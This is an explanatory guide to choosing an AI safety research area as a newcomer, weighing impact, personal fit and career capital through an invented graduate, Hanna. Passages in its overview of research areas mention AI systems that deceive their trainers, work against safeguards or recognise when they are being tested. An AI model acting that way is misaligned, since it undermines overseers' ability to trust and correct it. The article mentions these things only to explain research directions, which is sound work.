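# How a newcomer can choose an AI safety research area: personal fit, comparative advantage and when to switch

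## What is a newcomer to AI safety choosing between?

AI safety is research and related practical work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of the attention goes to misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers never intended. Misuse means that a person uses a working system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or designing a weapon. Definitions of the field vary. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, covers only technical work to prevent unintended effects of future systems, so it excludes misuse and policy. Training programmes tend to include both, and a newcomer looking for a first job will encounter the wider field.

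Researchers agree fairly well on which topics to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and reported a high level of agreement. It sorts technical research into four groups: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for the failures that still happen.

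Which of these matters most is much harder to settle, because the answer depends on what future AI systems will be like. Most AI companies focus on repeatedly adjusting a model based on its output. According to Arb Research, the case for that approach assumes, among many other things, that progress will be smooth and that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in AI control instead suppose that early powerful systems are misaligned and working against their safeguards, and ask how people could still get useful work out of them. Someone who expects deception will see little value in a method that works only on honest models. Arb Research's survey also collected the odds of an AI catastrophe that the leaders of five large companies had stated publicly, which ranged from about 0% to 25%. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours warns in its career review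 *AI safety technical research*, whose figures date from 2020 to 2023, that some researchers even think a rival approach makes catastrophe more likely.

### The research areas

The nonprofit MATS runs a 12-week research fellowship. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* divides the Winter 2027 round into seven tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and governance, systems security, strategy and forecasting, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. The empirical track is too broad to be a single choice, because it covers interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control, and the daily work differs quite a bit between them.

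**Interpretability** is the study of which internal computations produce a model's behaviour and whether people can understand them well enough to intervene. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer whole mechanisms. Others do what the survey's companion site, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), calls pragmatic interpretability, using lighter tools on concrete problems such as detecting hidden goals. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activity. In a day, a researcher might record that activity while a model answers a few thousand questions, train a probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and discover that the probe has learned to measure the length of the answer instead. The work suits people who are good at linear algebra, program quickly and are ready to drop a promising hypothesis.

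**Evaluations** test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether either crosses a threshold at which a company or government should act. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists separate lines of work on, for example, models' ability to carry out long tasks alone, their knowledge of biological weapons, and their awareness of their own situation. Evaluators spend much of the day building tasks, running models on them and reading the transcripts, often to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool in the test was broken. Casper and Mindermann describe persistent gaps between benchmark scores and reliability on real tasks. They add that some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust. The work therefore suits solid software engineers who are suspicious of their own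 measurements. They also need to write clearly, since decisions about releasing a model can rest on their reports. Biologists and security specialists are well placed to enter the area because they can recognise dangerous answers in their fields.

Research on **training methods for alignment and oversight** asks how to make a model behave as its developers intend, and how people can supervise work that they cannot fully check. The second problem goes by the name of scalable oversight. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it as keeping highly capable models helpful and honest even as they surpass human-level intelligence. One proposal has AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Researchers also build "model organisms", models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave, so as to study how the fault arises and which treatments remove it. Control research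 sits close by and shares many of the same people, though it concentrates on monitoring a system and stopping it in time. A typical day involves preparing training data, starting a run, comparing the result with a baseline and working out why the number moved. Machine learning engineering matters most, followed by the design of fair comparisons. (Far more people work on this than on most other areas, counting the companies' own training teams.)

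**Theory** researchers look for properties that would make a system safe and for ways to show that a system has them. According to 80,000 Hours, they spend much of their time proving theorems or inventing mathematical frameworks, often about systems that do not exist yet. Its rough test of fit is whether someone could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science. It also warned that theory had fewer openings, particularly for people who want to carry out research that someone else directs. That still looks right, since MATS lists six theory streams for Winter 2027 and more than thirty empirical ones.

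**Security** research protects the computer systems that advanced AI runs on. Its main concern, according to MATS's *Systems security*, is that successful alignment research achieves little if someone steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or tampers with the computers that train it. Topics include secure hardware, data centre defences, and side channels, which are leaks of secret information through, for example, timing or power use. As in other security jobs, researchers spend their days studying a system, trying to break it, writing up the flaws they find and testing the fixes. People who already know operating systems, networks or chips start with an advantage that others can't get from a short machine learning course.

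**Governance research** studies how governments and companies govern advanced AI and how they should. Some of it is technical, such as designing ways to verify what a data centre is computing, but much of it is reading laws, talking to officials and drafting proposals that a busy person can use. In its call for Winter 2027 applicants, MATS asked policy professionals for strong writing, familiarity with how government works and enough technical literacy to engage with AI systems. It particularly welcomed backgrounds in national security, cybersecurity, US–China relations, biosecurity and nuclear policy.

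The areas overlap, so a project on whether a model is lying may use an interpretability tool, a new evaluation and a training method. New areas also keep appearing. For example, Anthropic now takes fellows in model welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

### Area, role and employer

"Working on interpretability" leaves two other choices open, and newcomers often settle all three at once without noticing.

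One choice is the type of role. A research lead proposes projects, sets direction and usually manages people, while a research contributor carries the projects out. In empirical work, many contributors are engineers who build the training code, test environments and data pipelines that experiments run on. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that fit matters more than the title. It also reported that the vast majority of leads held a doctorate. Entry requirements at the junior level have loosened since then, and in 2026 MATS invited technical applicants with no machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. The roles are less distinct at small organisations. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a post by a research lead at the small research group Timaeus that was online by May 2025, uses "researcher" for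 a blend of scientist and engineer.

A newcomer can also choose a role outside research, such as running an organisation, managing a programme, recruiting or handling money. They should not treat these roles as second best. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of an assistant who saves a researcher an extra 10% of their time and so has about a tenth of that researcher's impact, which is a lot if the researcher is very productive.

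A newcomer also chooses an employer, and this choice has little to do with the research area. Arb Research finds people working on control, for example, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Company researchers can work directly on the newest models, but they are a small minority, since the safety team made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies the survey compared. Nonprofits have more freedom to criticise those companies but less computing power. Researchers at a government institute work near officials who can act on their findings. Universities leave room for questions that take longer to answer, but professors also teach and supervise students, and the pay is usually lower.

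### Four terms, and an invented newcomer

Hanna, an invented example, is 23 and has just finished a degree in computer science. She spent one summer at a software firm, and her code works and is easy to read. She also edited a student magazine and writes well, unlike most programmers she knows. She has never trained a large model, has published nothing, and has enough savings to live on for six months. Interpretability, evaluations and governance research all appeal to her, and after several weeks of reading she cannot tell which matters most.

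**Role impact** is how much good a typical person does in a role. EA Forum's *Role impact* breaks it into two parts, how important, neglected and solvable the problem is, and how much the person contributes to solving it. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical evaluations researcher does 10 units of good a year and a typical governance researcher does 6. Evaluations then has the higher role impact, whatever Hanna is like.

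**Personal fit** is how productive someone would be in a role over the long term, relative to others likely to take it. This follows the definition in 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* (published in 2021 and no longer updated since 2023), which multiplies an option's average impact by the person's fit with it. If Hanna would get twice as much done in governance research as the others likely to go into it, her fit is 2. Multiplying the area's average impact of 6 units by 2 gives her an expected impact of 12, compared with 10 as an average evaluations researcher.

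**Counterfactual impact** is the difference between what happens if someone takes a role and what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that in most cases the next-best candidate would have done the job instead, probably with similar skills and values. If Hanna would do 12 units of good in the governance post and that candidate would have done 9, she adds 3. This calculation is incomplete because the other candidate will now do something else, which may also be valuable.

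**Career capital** means the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that make later work more effective. A year in which Hanna helps to build a test, earns a good reference and saves some money may be worthwhile even if nobody ever uses the test. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* offers a calculation for people who think that time is short. Someone with five years to work who spends the first year only on training, and is then 30% more productive, produces 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 years' worth of output, against 5 for someone who starts at once. Training first produces more only if it raises output by more than a quarter.

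### Where the advice conflicts

None of these terms tells Hanna what to do, and people who use them with care still give different advice.

Advisers disagree about whether impact or fit should come first. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a Timaeus researcher argues that no single area can be a complete solution, so it is a mistake to ask which has the most impact, and that fit matters far more for a first job. An older 80,000 Hours scheme, summarised in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career choice framework*, also gives fit the most weight. But in 2021, 80,000 Hours recommended finding some high-impact paths first, then choosing among them by fit. A newcomer can let their talents decide if areas differ in value by a factor of two, but if they differ by a factor of a hundred, the newcomer needs to find out which areas are more valuable.

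Fit also depends on whom a person is compared with, and the sources use different comparisons. The 2021 article compares a person with others likely to take the job. The current guide, in 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, uses the typical person in the field. The Timaeus researcher uses the "median marginal person" and calls the resulting edge a comparative advantage, a term economists use for something else. Hanna's programming might look ordinary among applicants to an interpretability team but exceptional among policy analysts.

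The remaining disagreement is about how long to explore before committing to an area. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with a few hours of reading, then moving on to conversations and a project of one to four weeks, and only then trying an internship or further study. The searcher stops when their best guess stops changing. The Timaeus researcher advises beginners to pick something that looks remotely sensible, try it properly, and switch later if their reasons for choosing it turn out to be wrong. Hanna has six months of savings, so she could use that time to try all three areas, or she could choose one this week and spend the six months getting good at it.

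## Should estimated impact or personal fit decide the first job?

One answer is to try the most valuable work first. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022) makes this case to members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. tlevin argues that people rarely know whether they could be very good at something until they try it, and that careers seem to differ enormously in how much good they do. On this view, newcomers should list the things they might turn out to be very good at, start with the most valuable, and move down the list only when they have evidence that an option doesn't suit them. tlevin put technical AI safety research at the top, and was about 70% confident that more than half of early-career EAs should try it.

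If technical research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, then adding 0.01% to total technical research does more good than adding 0.1% to total policy work. So someone who could make a much larger proportional contribution to policy might still do more good in technical research. tlevin therefore wanted strong reasons for choosing anything other than the highest-impact option. tlevin had gone into policy because of an interest in it, an ability to write and speak well, and US citizenship, but in hindsight these reasons seemed too weak. A quick promotion in a competitive policy job would have been a better reason.

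In May 2023 tlevin withdrew the conclusion in a note at the top of the post. Governance and policy work now seemed more tractable than tlevin had thought, and alignment research less so. tlevin now advised most early-career EAs to try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit with something else. But tlevin stood by much of the reasoning, particularly the rule of picking the most important option and ruling it out only if differences in fit outweigh the large differences in importance. Someone following that rule would have chosen technical research in June 2022 and governance eleven months later. Starting in technical research might not have set them back much, since 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training.

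In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo (2023) recommended nearly the opposite that same month. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what a human mind can.) Ngo advised newcomers to choose among kinds of AI safety work "based primarily on your personal fit", meaning both what they are really good at and what they really enjoy. Ngo thought the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours' career review takes much the same view of the choice between leading research and contributing to it. Writing on the blog Cold Takes in 2023, Holden Karnofsky thought it better to spend a while building skills outside AI jobs than to rush into an AI job that fits only moderately well.

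Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, now recommends considering impact and personal fit in turn. In an interview for EconTalk's *Making your 80000 hours count* (2026), Todd advised people to shortlist work that would be good for the world and fulfilling, then choose the option they would be best at. The new edition of Todd's book, published in May 2026, ranks neither factor above the other. Readers compare jobs on five things, which Todd listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*: impact, career capital, personal fit, other sources of satisfaction, and how much the job would teach them about which work suits them. For people who can't tell which of several promising options is best, the current 80,000 Hours guide usually recommends the one that suits them best.

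### The product model

Both sides can accept the formula that Hanna used earlier, which comes from 80,000 Hours:

impact = role impact × personal fit

Doubling either factor doubles the result, so the formula gives no reason to settle one before the other. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(impact) = log(role impact) + log(personal fit)

When one role has more impact and the other is a better fit, the better choice depends on which difference is larger. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% get twice as much done as the average, B is the better choice unless a typical person in A does more than twice as much good as a typical person in B.

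Ngo and tlevin therefore disagree about how much importance and fit vary. According to tlevin, careers differ so much in importance that fit will seldom make up the difference. Ngo thinks fit varies more than importance, at least among jobs in AI safety.

The formula assumes that someone who is twice as productive does twice as much good, which could be false. According to tlevin, some researchers expected progress on alignment to come only from a handful of geniuses, with everyone else getting in the way. If they are right, a person at the 99th percentile adds almost nothing, and doubling their output doesn't help. Others, including people at Redwood Research and Anthropic, saw plenty of use for good engineers. Programmes like MATS, with its thirty-odd empirical streams, recruit as if the second group is right, in which case the formula is a reasonable approximation.

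### How uncertainty shrinks a lead

Hanna can only estimate the two gaps, and when an estimate puts one option far ahead, part of the lead is usually error. For example, 80,000 Hours' *The world's biggest problems* describes a ranking of health treatments in which the top treatment came out more than ten times as cost-effective as the average. The analysis turned out to contain mistakes that affected the top results. Statisticians would expect this, because an option reaches the top of a list partly by being good and partly by having errors in its favour (regression to the mean).

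How much to correct for it depends on how much the areas really differ and how wrong the estimates tend to be. As an illustration, we can measure each area's value on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where one unit is a factor of ten. Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of areas are within a factor of three of the middle one. Suppose the errors in the estimates also follow a bell curve, but with a standard deviation of 1, so about a third of estimates are wrong by more than a factor of ten.

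The variance of the estimates is then 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and only 0.25 of it comes from real differences between areas. The best guess at the true gap between two areas keeps that share of the observed gap:

0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

Say Hanna estimates that evaluations work is ten times as valuable as governance research, which is a gap of one unit. She should expect a true gap of only 0.2 units, which would make evaluations work about 1.6 times as valuable (10^0.2 ≈ 1.6). There is a 38% chance that governance research is more valuable. If she is twice as good a fit for governance research, she should choose that.

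Better estimates would change the answer. The table keeps the same illustrative spread of true values and varies the error.

| Typical error in an estimate | Share of the gap that survives | A tenfold lead becomes | Chance that the leader really is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.8 (0.25 units) | 0.80 | 6.3 | 99% |
| Factor of 3.2 (0.5 units) | 0.50 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Factor of 10 (1 unit) | 0.20 | 1.6 | 62% |
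| Factor of 100 (2 units) | 0.06 | 1.1 | 53% |

A twofold advantage in fit outweighs the tenfold lead in estimated value only when estimates are typically off by more than a factor of about six. Anyone who can usually estimate an area's value to within a factor of three should follow tlevin's rule.

The comparison so far has treated Hanna's fit as known, which unduly favors choosing by fit. Her fit is also an estimate, and people are bad at estimating fit. The 80,000 Hours guide reproduces a 2022 analysis of the tests that employers use to select staff. The best of them, the structured interview, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. Squaring that gives 0.18, the share of the variation in performance that the interview accounts for, which can be used here in the same way as the 0.2 above. If Hanna's guess about herself is as good as a structured interview, her apparent twofold advantage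 shrinks to 2 to the power of 0.18, or about 1.13, which puts evaluations work ahead again. For her better-fitting option to come out ahead, about two thirds of her apparent advantage (on the logarithmic scale) has to be real.

So the calculation supports choosing a job for fit that someone has tested, but not just because the job feels more suitable. Hanna would learn quite a lot about how well she does governance research from a few weeks of actually doing it, whereas she probably wouldn't learn from a few more weeks of reading whether governance matters more than evaluations.

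### How wrong are the estimates?

Nobody has measured the typical error in estimates of an area's value, and 1 unit is only a guess. But the available evidence suggests the error is large.

The most systematic attempt to rank areas is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Specialists rated 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and on whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings.

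Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and each rated only the few areas they knew. The top area, forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 based on three ratings for importance and four for tractability. If one of the four people who rated its tractability had scored it one point lower, the area would have fallen to third place. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank.

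The survey is more useful for broad patterns. Respondents rated practical evaluation and monitoring highly and traditional machine learning theory poorly. The five areas on which they agreed most all concerned evaluation, monitoring or detection, while they disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms. The survey left out governance, so it can't help Hanna compare evaluations with governance research. It also asked what $10 million would achieve, which may be a poor guide to what one more junior researcher would achieve.

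Individual calculations can be wrong by much more. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) compared a career in safety research with donating to effective global health charities. Hazem, a first-year university student facing that choice, concluded that the research was worth about $5.1 million a year in donations. The calculation assumed that the risk of catastrophe falls by 5% each time the total amount of safety research doubles, though Hazem noted that nobody had measured this. It also used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate had been 25%, or 33 times as high, so this input alone was off by 1.5 units.

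A mistaken estimate of the chance of catastrophe wouldn't affect a choice between two areas of AI safety, because a higher chance makes interpretability, evaluations and governance research all more valuable by the same factor. It matters only when someone compares AI safety with another problem. A mistaken belief about whether future models will deceive their trainers does distort the choice of area, as does any other error that favours some areas over others.

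Asking more people reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose Hanna averages the estimates of ten advisers, each with an error of 1 unit. If their errors are unrelated, the variance of the average error falls from 1 to 0.1, and a tenfold lead shrinks only to about fivefold. But if half of the variance comes from an assumption that all ten share, the variance falls only to 0.55. The lead then shrinks to about twofold, and would still be about twofold with a thousand advisers.

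Experts do seem to share assumptions in this way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and they differed on how much AI safety matters. A newcomer who gets all their advice from people already working in AI safety will probably hear mostly from the second group. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues had a related problem, because respondents rated areas in which they had expertise and their anonymity meant nobody could check whether they had favoured their own.

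### Areas that achieve nothing or do harm

*The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a 2023 post about picking an alignment project, raises an objection that the bell curves leave out. Research can be so specific to one of today's models that the results won't carry over to more advanced AI, or so abstract that it won't connect with any real system in time. Irrelevant work has no impact however well it suits the person doing it, so they would help more by working on a useful approach, even at a disadvantage.

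This is true in hindsight, but a newcomer has to choose before knowing whether an area will prove irrelevant. Suppose governance research has a 40% chance of proving irrelevant and evaluations work a 10% chance, and the two are otherwise equally valuable. Their expected values are then 0.6 and 0.9. A twofold advantage in fit for governance would raise its value to 1.2, so it would still be the better choice. Governance would need a more than 55% chance of irrelevance to reverse that, and a newcomer would need good grounds for such a figure.

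Good grounds for ruling out an area are hard to find. The same post accepts that an approach can look too narrow on one view of AI and too abstract on another, and uses its author's own research as an example. 80,000 Hours warns that people in the field will probably find someone who thinks their work is useless, whatever they work on. Ruling out every area that has a serious critic would leave nothing, so it makes more sense to rule out an area when the objection to it is specific and its defenders have no good answer. Even Ngo advises against some lines of research because the criticism of their core ideas seemed compelling and the defences didn't.

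Harm is a bigger problem for the fit-first view, because under the formula a person who is twice as productive then does twice as much damage. Two commenters on Hazem's calculation think that this danger is common. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued that the hard part is making the impact positive at all, since even worthless research does harm by taking up attention. Michael Dickens believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise, and wouldn't advise anyone to start a career in the field without a theory of how that happened and how they will avoid repeating it. Neither gave figures to support this. Dickens would have preferred more theoretical work, which the specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues tended to rank low, so a newcomer can't simply defer to the experts here either.

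A modest change in the chance of harm can reverse a decision. For example, an area with a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 4. For someone with a fit of 2, that becomes 8, which beats a harmless area worth 6 at average fit. If the chance of harm rises to 40%, the 8 falls to 4 and the harmless area becomes the better choice. So for work that could plausibly speed up AI development, whether it is likely to help or harm deserves more thought than fit.

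### Fit, enjoyment and prestige

Ngo counts enjoyment as part of fit, while 80,000 Hours' formal definition compares only productivity. The product model works only with the narrower definition, because enjoying a job doesn't by itself multiply anyone's output. Enjoyment and productivity are only loosely related. In the analysis of selection tests, the match between a person's interests and the job had a correlation of 0.24 with performance, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

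Enjoyment matters more for whether people stay. 80,000 Hours would almost never encourage someone to enter a career they dislike, because success takes years and they are unlikely to last that long. That is a reason to rule out work a person can't stand, but only a weak reason to choose the most enjoyable of three tolerable options for impact. People may also care about enjoying their work for its own sake.

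People can also use *personal fit* to justify staying where they are. A 2024 post, *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, advises people to identify high-impact careers first and only then ask which might suit them. One reader replied that this is really hard for someone who has cared about a single cause for most of their adult life, and preferred to help such people do more good on their current path.

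Prestige also distorts the judgement. 80,000 Hours often sees people pursue jobs for their status while ruling out whole fields, such as government, without knowing what people there do all day. In tlevin's experience, people also decide that they aren't suited to technical research because those around them seem much cleverer, when sometimes the others have only learned concepts and vocabulary that would take a couple of weeks to pick up. Hanna may be making this mistake, because she knows that she writes better than most programmers only from having spent three years among them.

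### Choosing a problem and choosing an area

The two camps often answer different questions. Ngo assumes that AGI safety is the most effective way to influence the future, and so has already chosen the problem by impact before using fit to choose a job. In *How I made my career choices*, a safety researcher likewise describes picking the field partly for its influence on the future, then looking within it for work that felt "joyful / easy", which took about a year and a half of trying things to find.

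80,000 Hours likewise gives impact-first advice about problems and fit-first advice about roles. Its article *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver*, which relies on data up to 2022, argues that some problems are over 100 times as big as others and some over 100 times as neglected. Multiplying these differences would make work on some problems 10,000 times as valuable as work on others, but 80,000 Hours recommends acting as if the difference were closer to 1,000 times. In May 2026, Todd still counted focusing on big, neglected and potentially solvable problems among the organisation's most important advice.

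The shrinkage calculation shows how both kinds of advice can be right. Suppose the true values of whole problems have a standard deviation of 1 unit, twice the figure for areas, and the estimates are as unreliable as before. Half of an observed gap then remains after shrinkage, so an apparent hundredfold lead shrinks to about tenfold. Between two areas of AI safety, the same apparent lead would shrink to about 2.5-fold. Areas probably do differ less than problems, because they all address the same risk, so its size doesn't affect the comparison.

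A large enough personal advantage can justify working on a less pressing problem. 80,000 Hours once advised someone who could either take a senior post in international development policy or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. It considered emerging technology the more pressing problem, but recommended international development because the person seemed able to contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post, which was also a better fit.

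tlevin and Ngo do disagree about the choice between technical and governance work. tlevin thinks the two differ greatly in importance, while Ngo treats the choice like any other between jobs in the same field. Ngo's position is stronger, mainly because tlevin's own ranking of the two reversed in less than a year. An estimated advantage that can disappear that quickly shouldn't outweigh a solid difference in fit.

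Hanna has already settled on AI safety, so her choice is the kind where fit should matter most. She should drop any of her three areas that she has a specific reason to think is useless or harmful, and treat the rest as nearly tied unless their estimated impacts differ greatly. Hazem's hunch is that a comparison between careers is worth acting on only if they differ at least fivefold. But Hanna doesn't yet have solid evidence that she fits one area better than another. Her belief that she would do twice as well in governance research rests on a student magazine, and she has never written a policy paper or built an evaluation.

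## How can a newcomer find out where they fit?

Hanna could test her belief about governance research by doing some. Whether that is worth her time depends on how much people differ in how well they do this work, and how much of that difference a short trial can detect.

### How much people differ

Research output fits a heavy-tailed curve, in which a few very large values make up much of the total, better than a bell curve, in which most people are close to the average. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) found this in all 54 fields it examined, by counting the papers that 490,185 researchers published in their field's five leading journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve predicts about 35 researchers with ten or more papers, but there were 460. The study was testing psychologists' long-held assumption that performance at work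 follows a bell curve. It also covered entertainers, politicians and athletes, which brought the total to 633,263 people.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that such extreme results may come from the choice of measures. The agriculture figures show how this could happen, because they leave out scientists with no papers and ignore papers in all other journals. The average author had only 1.9 papers, and a busy scientist who published mostly elsewhere looks the same as a student who wrote one paper and left.

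In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd gathered figures from many occupations. The table shows output at two high ranks as a multiple of the median person's output.

| Measure | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Output in moderately complex jobs, such as cook | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 2.1 | 3.8 |
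| Citations over a scientist's career | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 3.8 | 26 |

The review also reports shares of total output, some of which look wrong. By its figures, the top 1% of cooks produce 3.7% of all cooks' output, close to the 4.0% of papers that the top 1% of scientists write. But the standard deviation it gives for cooks, 32% of the average, implies a share of only about 1.8%. So research differs from routine work by more than Daniel and Todd suggest.

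In the other direction, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review, suggests that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. But the review's figures for scientists imply only about 1.5 times as many citations at the 90th percentile and twice as many at the 95th, which is still a lot to gain from choosing a better area. In its current guide, 80,000 Hours still argues that fit matters more than people think because performance differs so much.

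### Luck and what anyone could have predicted

These figures all describe what people ended up achieving. 80,000 Hours notes that a lottery also produces enormous differences, even though every ticket starts with the same chance. Early success can also lead to more success, because researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite, and a popular author starts the next book with more readers. In the EA Forum discussion of the review *How much does performance differ between people*, one reader doubted that an author who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long is 25 times as talented. The reader thought it more likely that the author and the marketing team were a little better in a market where the winner takes most.

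Citation data from physics can be used to roughly separate a scientist's contribution from luck. Sinatra and colleagues, whose 2016 paper Daniel and Todd discuss, studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. In their model, a paper's citations are the product of a personal factor, which stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and luck, which changes with every paper. A scientist at the 90th percentile for the personal factor gets 1.8 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist, while a paper at the 90th percentile for luck gets 3.4 times as many as the median paper.

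On a logarithmic scale, those spreads correspond to variances of about 0.21 for the scientist and 0.93 for luck. Luck averages out as papers accumulate. After n papers, the share of the differences in scientists' average results that comes from the scientists themselves is

0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This gives 18% after one paper, 53% after five and 82% after twenty. Even these shares may overstate the role of talent, since a fashionable specialty or a famous department could also help someone for a whole career. So Hanna shouldn't conclude much about her ability from how well her first paper does.

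Some early differences do last. In Agarwal and Gaulé's 2018 study of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Daniel and Todd cite, each extra point a teenager scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later on and 4.5% more citations. On the 42-point exam, a ten-point lead would be associated with about 55% more citations.

Outside science, there is much less evidence that anyone can identify top performers in advance. Daniel and Todd guess that large, partly predictable differences are common in complex work, but they call this debatable, and the review left them slightly less confident. One argument for their guess is that output in complex work is the product of several abilities, so someone who is better at all of them gets far more done. A reader in the forum discussion checked this by simulating the product of two abilities that vary as much as IQ scores do. The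 top 1% produced only 1.6% of the total, so multiplying abilities leads to large differences in output only when there are many factors or people differ widely in each.

### From a test score to a rank

Employers have the same problem as Hanna, and psychologists have studied their hiring methods for a century. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing staff. It reported each method's correlation with job performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Work samples, in which a candidate does a piece of the job, had the highest correlation, 0.54.

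*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the 0.42 figure for structured interviews used earlier, found that many of these estimates were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. When an employer hires only people with high scores, the scores of its staff vary little, which weakens the correlation with performance. Researchers therefore adjusted the correlations upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had been chosen in some other way. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' do, so the large adjustment was a mistake. Some specialists object that leaving out the adjustment makes the new estimates too low.

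The table shows the 1998 estimates and the revised ones published in a journal in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both sets. The last column applies the 2022 estimate to someone who scores higher on the test than 90% of candidates.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Best guess at rank in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
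| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 70th percentile |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 70th percentile |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 66th percentile |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 65th percentile |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 60th percentile |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 54th percentile |

Suppose Hanna does a trial task for an evaluations team and beats 90% of the other candidates. On a bell curve, that puts her 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.33 gives 0.42 standard deviations, so the best estimate of her actual rank is the 66th percentile. There is still a 33% chance that she belongs in the bottom half, and an 18% chance that she belongs in the top tenth, compared with 10% before she did the task.

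Suppose she also does a governance task and scores exactly average. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, there is about a 62% chance that she really is better suited to evaluations. If output in evaluations varies as much as citations do in physics, someone at the 66th percentile produces about 1.4 times as much as the median person. So even two tests with very different results wouldn't establish the twofold advantage she once assumed based on a student magazine.

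She would learn more from several different tests. When Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods, the average correlation was 0.47, which would put her best guess at the 73rd percentile. They also found that each method works much better in some settings than in others. For structured interviews, the correlation should be below 0.18 in about one setting in ten.

These numbers may be optimistic for a beginner. Sackett and colleagues note that work samples and job knowledge tests generally don't suit entry-level hiring when people learn the skills after they start. If someone builds an evaluation to test their fit, the result partly reflects whether they have built one before. The studies also mostly test predictions of performance over the next couple of years, and 80,000 Hours expects longer forecasts to be less accurate.

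Even so, tests close to the work do better than an unstructured interview, which 80,000 Hours considers the closest thing to trusting one's gut. It suggests asking people who recruit in the field which traits matter most, then asking how one compares on each, as in a structured interview. It also recommends averaging at least five people's predictions. Experts may be most useful for the clear cases. In the forum discussion, a reader cited a Canadian service that rates inventions for their inventors. Of the top-rated inventions, 55% succeeded commercially, while none of the lowest-rated did, but another reader noticed that the ratings in between did much less to separate successes from failures.

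### From a weekend to a job

**A weekend replication** takes about 16 hours. Hanna could try to reproduce one small result from an interpretability paper, such as the accuracy of a probe on an open model. She would find out whether she can get unfamiliar code to run and whether she wants to keep going after getting a wrong answer. A weekend is only enough time for a small part of most papers. According to the 80,000 Hours career review, whose hiring advice dates from 2023 or earlier, Google DeepMind's rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

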